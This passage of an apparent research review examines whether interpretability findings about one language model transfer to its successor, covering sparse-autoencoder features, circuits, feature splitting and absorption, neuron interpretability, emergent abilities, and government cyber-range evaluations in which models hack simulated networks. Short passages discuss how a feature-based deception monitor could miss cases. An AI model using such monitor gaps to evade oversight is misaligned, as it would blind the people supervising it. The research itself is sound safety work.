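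The average best correlation was 0.681, far above the random baseline of about 0.2. Matching Pythia against a second Pythia trained from a different random start gave 0.725, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining did. Matching two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia gave only 0.806. Correlations do not add up neatly, but more than half of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect 1 appeared even when the model had not changed.

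Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba does what induction heads do in a transformer. In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses that record to look up the answer. Mamba merges neighbouring tokens with a different kind of layer and stores the result in a running memory, one position later than a transformer would. The two models use essentially the same algorithm, although none of their parts correspond.

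The best-matched features were mostly those for very simple things, such as single words, prefixes and punctuation marks. Features for broader themes typically had match scores between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these lower scores may be misleading, because two features can stand for the same theme and still respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that definitely belonged to only one of the two architectures.

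In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features are arranged in the same way in different models. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then measured how well a linear transformation could line up the two sets, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195.

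These scores cover only the pairs that remained, typically about 20 per cent, after Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no top word in common, and cases in which several features matched the same partner. The high scores are not evidence about the discarded features. Some of those may well be shared, so 20 per cent is not an estimate of how much the models have in common.

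Their comparison of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B is closer to comparing a model with its developer's next release. It kept only 7 per cent of the pairs and scored 0.3. That may understate the similarity, because the two dictionaries differed in type and size, and the comparison covered a single late layer, where scores were also lower in the other families.

Circuits vary more than features when the models come from different developers. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which routes each token through 8 of 64 specialised sub-networks. All three nearly always prefer the right name to the wrong one in sentences about John and Mary. Xu removed four types of attention head that might produce this preference, one type at a time, and measured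 the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% before removal) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

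A researcher who had worked out how Pythia does the task would start with the previous-token heads in OLMo, which would be the wrong place to look. The same problem arose when models had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All three models were right 99.6 per cent of the time. Removing five heads chosen for the task lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points and OLMo's by less than one, although OLMo's confidence also fell.

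Xu tested four tasks in each model and concludes that no two of the twelve combinations had the same main circuit with a similar effect. That is slightly too strong, because previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE when the task was to remember which person lived in which city. Removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

Xu's results also conflict with the Pythia study. Tigges and colleagues found that heads which copy the right name were important across a range of Pythia sizes, including 1B, but removing the name-attending heads from Pythia 1B in Xu's experiment slightly improved its accuracy. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads that passed a causal test and measured the gap between the scores of the two names, while Xu chose heads by where they attend and counted top predictions. When Xu removed the last two types of head in the table together,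 Pythia 1B began to prefer the wrong name, so those heads did contribute. Some of the apparent difference between "the algorithm stays the same" and "the circuits differ" may therefore come from how researchers measure it.

The rest probably reflects a real difference between families. The Pythia models share their training data and basic design, whereas Xu's three models differ in data, design or both. A successor should be closer to the Pythia case if it is trained on similar data with a similar recipe, and closer to Xu's if it changes both.

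Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, reports a cleaner split between what carries over and what does not. Wilam compared two programming models from different Chinese developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts from the Python language and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it in varied ways and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. If $A$ is that set, and $B$ is the set found when the word "for" appears only in places like comments and text strings, then

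$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

is the share of neurons that respond to the concept and not merely to the word.

Concepts ranked fairly similarly by fraction in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, however, the fractions peaked at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. A list of concepts from one model would be a useful guide to the other, but a probe fixed at the same layer would miss the peak. The correlations show that both models use neurons for roughly the same concepts, but not whether those neurons compute anything in the same way.

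### What dictionaries leave out

Two models can share a mechanism that researchers don't understand in either one, partly because sparse autoencoder dictionaries lose information. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this loss as the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

If the error were random noise, nobody could predict it from $x$. Engels and colleagues found the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ came closest to $e$, and split the error into two parts:

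$$e = Bx + n(x).$$

The predictable part, $Bx$, made up about half of the error. It suggests that dictionaries systematically miss groups of directions, some of which may be features that a larger dictionary would learn. The remainder, $n(x)$, is more troubling because in the middle layers it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as they used the same number of features at a time. New dictionaries trained on this remainder alone learned features that were harder to interpret.

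The remainder also affects the model's predictions, since both parts of the error contributed to the loss of predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to their size. Larger dictionaries mostly performed poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so scaling up the dictionaries would leave many of the same gaps.

Any model has an unexplained part from the day its training ends, whether or not it has new capabilities. A successor may inherit that part or replace it. The studies by Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues cannot show which, because they compare only what dictionaries have found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features their dictionaries missed might behave differently across models. Such measurements will tend to make the shared part look better understood than it is, because researchers can count a feature as shared only if a dictionary contains it.

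### Two dictionaries for one model

The entries in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries one to one and called a pair shared if its two reading directions and its two writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

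The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had no close equivalent.

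Dictionaries trained with the older method, which Cunningham and colleagues used, agreed with one another more than those trained with the newer method, which allows a fixed number of features at a time. Larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat it as the list of features the model really uses.

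That weakens the idea that part of an old model is settled and "understood". If a researcher labelled every entry in one dictionary, a colleague who trained another with a different random seed would have thousands of sensible entries that the first researcher had never seen. It also means that a failed match between models can mislead, since two identical models could seem to differ in more than half of their features.

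More recent work makes the differences between dictionaries look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a newly trained dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and were mostly triggered by uncommon details of wording. As a group, the unstable features often covered the same small set of directions from one dictionary to the next, but each dictionary divided those directions into different features.

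This is reassuring about ordinary text but less so about rare behaviour, because a feature that is seldom active has little effect on average, even if it is decisive when active.

### One task, several circuits

Circuits have a similar problem. Researchers usually write a set of prompts for a task, find one circuit and present it as the way the model does that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether one circuit is enough. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every part disabled.

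An initial experiment deliberately mixed two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B: addition, and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms were clearly different. Yet a search on the mixed prompts produced one circuit that combined parts of both and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A high score therefore does not show that a researcher has found a single mechanism.

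Rai and colleagues then varied the prompts within a task, for example by using three people instead of two or by changing active sentences to passive ones. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. On the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

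They also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The median was 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.54 for those that transferred in both. Overlap therefore hardly distinguishes pairs that transfer in both directions from pairs that transfer in only one. The same caution applies to comparisons between models, where a large overlap does not prove a common mechanism.

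Still, in 129 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit worked on the other variant, and sequence completion transferred perfectly. But the name task in GPT-2 small, which has one of the best-known circuits in the field, had seven pairs of variants, and none transferred in both directions. Explanations of such tasks may cover only the sentence patterns that researchers happened to use.

For large commercial models, the best available figure is still from Lindsey and colleagues, who could explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled about one in four prompts. The figure does not separate abilities that Haiku inherited from those that were new. It also covers only prompts the researchers chose, and a tested explanation of how the model handles one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded.

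### Whether the shared part is the understood part

Premise 1 is false as a general claim about what models have in common. If a successor were an exact copy of its predecessor, it would share everything, so premise 1 would imply that researchers understood it well. They would not, because the copy would have the same unexplained activations and the same circuits that fail when somebody rewords the prompt.

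The reverse claim, that most of what researchers understand is shared, holds up better, at least for features and simple algorithms. It supports a weaker version of premise 1, that researchers understand the shared part better than the new part. But the advantage may be small. Nobody has measured what fraction of the shared mechanisms in a large model researchers have explained, though from the evidence it seems much closer to the 5 per cent in the earlier invented example than to the 60 per cent.

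That changes which recommendations the pessimistic argument supports. A researcher who followed Olah's plan today and inspected only the differences between two models would skip many old mechanisms that nobody has explained.

The gap is probably widest for the mechanisms that safety researchers care about most, such as deception and long-range planning. These are more like the broad themes that match poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison than the punctuation marks that match well.

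## Feature splitting: new concepts or finer versions of old ones

Premise 2 is that a successor's new capabilities rest on new mechanisms, but a new feature can be a finer version of an old one. If a larger model can distinguish ten kinds of fraud and its predecessor could not, it may have ten features unlike any in the predecessor, or it may have split one broad "fraud" feature into ten. In the second case, a researcher who knows the old feature also knows where to start looking for the new ones. Researchers have seen features split many times, but mostly by enlarging the dictionary while keeping the model the same.

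### How one feature becomes three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Among other things, they followed base64, a code for writing computer data as letters and digits, in which "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=".

The dictionary with 512 entries had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more base64 features.

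A short calculation shows why extra entries produce a split. Suppose that letters in base64 give the activation vector $m+\delta$ and digits give $m-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and at right angles to $m$. A dictionary with one entry to spare for base64 does best to point it along $m$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ on every base64 token. If base64 makes up a fraction $p$ of all tokens, a second entry reduces the average error by

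$$p\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The sparsity penalty barely changes, because only one of the two entries is active at a time. Training will therefore use an entry for this distinction once no other use of the entry would reduce the loss more. As the dictionary grows, it captures rarer (smaller $p$) or subtler (smaller $\delta$) distinctions that the model was already making.

The finer features also differ in what they lead the model to predict. A broad feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary had a version for machine-learning papers that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. But the features do not form a neat tree, as Bricken and colleagues found that they can merge as well as split between a small dictionary and a larger one.

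"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary gives a "summary" of that set. If so, an old label such as "base64" is incomplete but still true of every feature that the original one splits into.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tried the same thing on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes experiments with three dictionaries for the model's middle layer. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

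| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Unlike the San Francisco features, the earthquake features are not a clear case of splitting. The two larger dictionaries had a group of them, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

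Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

How often a concept appears in text largely predicted whether it had a feature of its own. The researchers checked 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in each category, using names that are a single word. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a feature was similar across the categories, and slightly below

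$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. Because so many entries were dead, making the dictionary 32 times larger lowered this threshold only about 11-fold.

A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still capture it through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The researchers also could not tell whether the dictionaries' training data or Sonnet's determined the threshold, because the dictionaries were trained on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's.

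### The dictionary grew, but the model did not

Sonnet's weights were the same in all three cases, so the earthquake features were new only to the researchers. Sonnet had represented earthquakes all along. The experiments directly show what the tool can resolve. They suggest what a larger model would add only by analogy, assuming that a network uses extra room the way a dictionary uses extra entries.

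Testing that assumption requires models of different sizes. Researchers could train a small and a large model on the same data, then train dictionaries of several sizes on each. A feature of the large model would count as new only if none of the small model's dictionaries, even the largest, contained it or a broader version of it. Comparing the small model with a second one, trained from a different random initialization, would show how many features fail to match by chance.

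Because even a very large dictionary leaves things out, the researchers should also check directly whether the small model represents the distinction. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a suitable tool, a simple classifier that tries to detect a property of the text from only $k$ of the model's neurons. If such a classifier could separate encoded text from other base64 in the small model, the distinction would be old, even if the dictionaries had no feature for it. The small model might still never have used it.

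Lan and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma 2, but their scores do not show whether the larger model's unmatched features are new or are refinements of the smaller model's features.

### Sorting new features from refinements

Within a single model, a method called stitching can distinguish new concepts from finer versions of old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs the model's activations better, the feature carries information that the dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice, so the feature is a version of one it already had.

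Trying every combination would take too long, so they use a shortcut. They compare the direction $w$ of a feature in the larger dictionary with every direction $v_j$ in the smaller one, and call the feature novel if

$$\max_j \cos(w, v_j) < \theta .$$

Leask and colleagues applied this to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and to two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries contained both novel features and refinements. In GPT-2 small, they could turn the 768-feature dictionary into one with 12,288 features in four doublings, each time adding the novel features and then swapping in the refinements. Both steps reduced the error on average, which means that small dictionaries miss some concepts and represent others too coarsely.

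The line between novel features and refinements is partly a choice. The threshold $\theta$, chosen after exploring the data, was 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma, so a feature whose best match scored 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 small and as a refinement in Gemma.

Some of the refinements resembled several old features at once. Suppose a small dictionary has entries for three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two entries. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty even though the nine entries contain no more information than the six. In GPT-2 small, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

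Old labels describe such combinations well. Someone who already has labels for "blue" and "square" can understand a "blue square" feature. The combinations also make the number of features a poor measure of novelty, because a dictionary can gain thousands of combinations without capturing anything it had missed.

Stitching works because both dictionaries describe the same activations. To use it on a model and its successor, researchers would first have to align the two models' coordinates, and errors in the alignment would look like novel features.

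### Absorption, or how an old label becomes wrong

A larger dictionary can also make a previously correct label inaccurate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to detect words beginning with "s". It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A feature specific to that word was active instead.

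That narrow feature had taken over the broad one's role. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the broad feature's did, but it was about five times as strongly active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount in total. When the researchers removed only the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

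The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" produces the activation $s+t$. A dictionary with one entry for each direction uses strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with an entry along $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only that entry, at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training drives the "starts with S" entry to be inactive whenever the word is "short".

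Feature absorption happens when one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". On artificial data with four independent features, an autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature instead appeared only alongside another, the narrower feature absorbed the broader one. Absorption also occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

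Ordinary splitting is much less of a problem than absorption. In another Gemma dictionary, one feature covered words beginning with a capital "L" and another covered those with a lowercase "l". A researcher who finds both features has the whole concept. With absorption, the broad feature still looks right on all its strongest examples, and only a test on "short" would show that it misses that word.

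Suppose a safety team uses a feature labelled "deception" to monitor an old model. For the successor, the team trains a larger dictionary that includes a narrow feature for forged invoices. The new "deception" feature may not activate on forged invoices, even if the successor represents them as deceptive exactly as the old model did. Unlike in the cases that worried tsvibt, the old understanding of the model is still correct, and the error comes from the new dictionary.

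The team could avoid the problem by training a simple classifier directly on the model's activations. In the first-letter experiments, such classifiers beat the best dictionary features. But training them requires labelled examples of what they should detect, which don't exist for a danger nobody has anticipated.

### Neurons that differentiate as the model grows

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can often do without dictionaries. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay attributes most of the apparent muddle to outdated network designs and weak tools.

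Cammarata trained a modernised version of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that its neurons were broadly interpretable at every size. Where a small version might have one neuron that responded to many kinds of car, larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

Shrinking a layer gave a similar result. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, rather than by random mixtures.

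This is much better evidence about successors than dictionaries for one model, however many there are, and it suggests that new features are finer versions of old ones. If a language model grew in the same way, its predecessor's labels would name the broad categories that the new features fall into. But Cammarata changed only the classifier's size, and a larger classifier trained on the same pictures develops finer versions of the same concepts. Developers usually also give a successor language model new data and new kinds of training, and the new material could well produce concepts that don't refine any old one.

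Neurons also change in ways that don't fit either "finer" or "new". Cammarata reports a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a researcher with only the label "iy" would not predict the last one. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that still seem to respond to unrelated things.

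### An audit of Qwen3-32B and its companion paper

A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the gap between them does not measure progress.

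The 90 per cent figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the figure is only a rough guide.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

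AI agents then investigated neurons and described them in words. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of real text.

A passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from a random passage, so similar passages make a harder test. DeepTech深科技 describes such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which agents wrote new examples that should activate a neuron and similar ones that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, the neuron activated strongly on 76 per cent of the examples meant to activate it and 11 per cent of the similar ones. Descriptions of that quality are useful for exploring a model, but a monitor that missed a quarter of cases would be a poor safeguard.

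It also matters whether a neuron is described by what activates it or by what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. Judged by its output, the neuron has one function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

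### How many neurons a larger model needs

Readable neurons help less if a larger model uses many more of them at each step. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Goodfire by repeating the switching-off test on 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
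|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply.

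Goodfire and the reply measured different things, although the reply's title suggests a contradiction. Goodfire's 90 per cent concerns whether a person can describe a neuron, while the reply counts neurons without checking any descriptions. Even if a large model needed 286,000 neurons for a token, every one of them could be readable.

The number of needed neurons matters because the same failure rate leaves more of them unexplained in a larger model. If we assume that 3 per cent could not be explained in every Gemma 3 model, a rate taken from the middle of the Qwen3-32B range, the smallest model would use about 420 unexplained neurons per token and the largest about 8,600, although coverage would be 97 per cent in both. The count does not show whether the larger model's extra neurons are mostly refinements. If they are, a researcher could group them under familiar headings and would not have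 to study each one from scratch.

inneratom-ai also raises a doubt about how clean the neurons really are in mixture-of-experts models. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but the system that assigns tokens to experts had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The reply did not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the assignment depends much less on what the token is.

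### Rare features

Nearly all of this evidence is about what a model does often. The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet implies that, to have a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, some 80 times as many as Anthropic's largest had. That concept would appear a thousand times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens a day.

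A real advantage of Cammarata's approach is that neurons are available to study whether or not a dictionary captures them. But researchers still describe them from the texts they happen to examine. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about ten times in Goodfire's 10 billion. The companion paper includes a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, so a label can be right nearly all the time and still miss one of a neuron's roles. A 2.9 per cent rise in average loss could also hide the complete failure of an ability that the test texts hardly used.

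testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, therefore asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. The post proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, and prompts with an invented pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. Safety researchers care about such inputs because they can bring out behaviour that ordinary text does not.

The strongest argument for pessimism is that researchers could miss a disproportionate share of what a successor adds. According to the theory that networks learn frequent skills first, the skills a larger model adds will tend to be rarer. A dictionary is most likely to lack the features for these rarer skills, and every dictionary also leaves some of the model unexplained.

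A rare feature can still be related to earlier ones, however. Most of the fine-grained San Francisco features are presumably rare too, and they can be found directly from the old label. The earthquake features had no such parent in the smallest dictionary. Refinement weakens premise 2 to the extent that a successor's rare features resemble the San Francisco ones, and results from image classifiers suggest that many will. Nobody yet seems to know the proportion for language models trained on new material.

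## Sudden gains in ability and what happens inside the network

Premise 2, that new capabilities rest on new mechanisms, seems most plausible when an ability arrives suddenly. If one model always fails a task and a later one always succeeds, the later model appears to have a part that the earlier one lacked. Researchers have tracked the internals of a few small networks during such jumps. In some, a new component formed during the jump, while in others it had been growing for some time, or the jump came largely from how researchers measured performance.

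### A jump between two OpenAI models

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can hack by placing them in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, of which there were 11 according to Thesis9's news report on the test, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, but neither obviously explains the gap between the two models.

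GPT-6 Astra also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built its own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before. This may reflect a new mechanism, but the institute's description covers only behaviour. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, in which case the ability was partly present in the earlier model but not elicited. Sol is also OpenAI's cheaper line, so the two models may differ in more than their generation.

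More finely graded tests show a less dramatic change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on single tasks, multi-stage attacks, and real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
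| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already do most of the individual tasks in two of the three areas. The gap is much wider on long attacks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about this kind of result a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers required 175 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these jumps.

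Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $p^L$. For a task with 20 steps,

$$0.80^{20} \approx 0.01, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 .$$

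Success rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent, although the average number of correct steps rises only from 16 to 19. On a 50-question test, the weaker model would score zero more often than not, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose with size while their scores stayed near chance.

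Some jumps still appear when the objection is taken into account. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice exams, and found that this probability still rose sharply once the model's overall loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result would fall below their threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

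The dispute is about scores, and whether a score curve is smooth or sharp does not show whether something new formed inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a check of the mechanism as a separate test that a claim of emergence should pass, in addition to checks on the metric and the prompt.

If an attack on the cyber range took 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 85 to 99.5 per cent would lift the success rate from 4 to 90 per cent without any new mechanism. But if GPT-5.6 Sol could do 19 of the steps perfectly and the last one never, it would fail every time, and GPT-6 Astra would have needed a new mechanism to succeed.

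Records of partial progress help to separate these cases. A model whose attempts all end at the same step may lack a component, while one whose attempts end at many different steps probably has the components but uses them unreliably. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes such records for an easier range with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

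### Induction heads form in a short window

To find out what happens inside a network, researchers have to examine it repeatedly as it trains. The best-known example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), studies how language models learn to use repeated text. If "Zelda Fitzgerald" appears in an article and "Zelda" appears again later, an induction head lets the model predict "Fitzgerald" even if the name was not in its training data.

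Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, this gain appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The model's overall loss, which normally falls smoothly, had a visible bump during that period.

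Induction heads form at the same time as the jump in a model's ability to use context, but the two may have a common cause, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested a change to the model's design. A normal one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because they rely on an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. The altered attention mechanism let each position use information about the token before it, which made one layer enough. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, while ordinary ones did not. In small models, removing the induction heads also removed most of the gain from context. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mainly that the timing matched.

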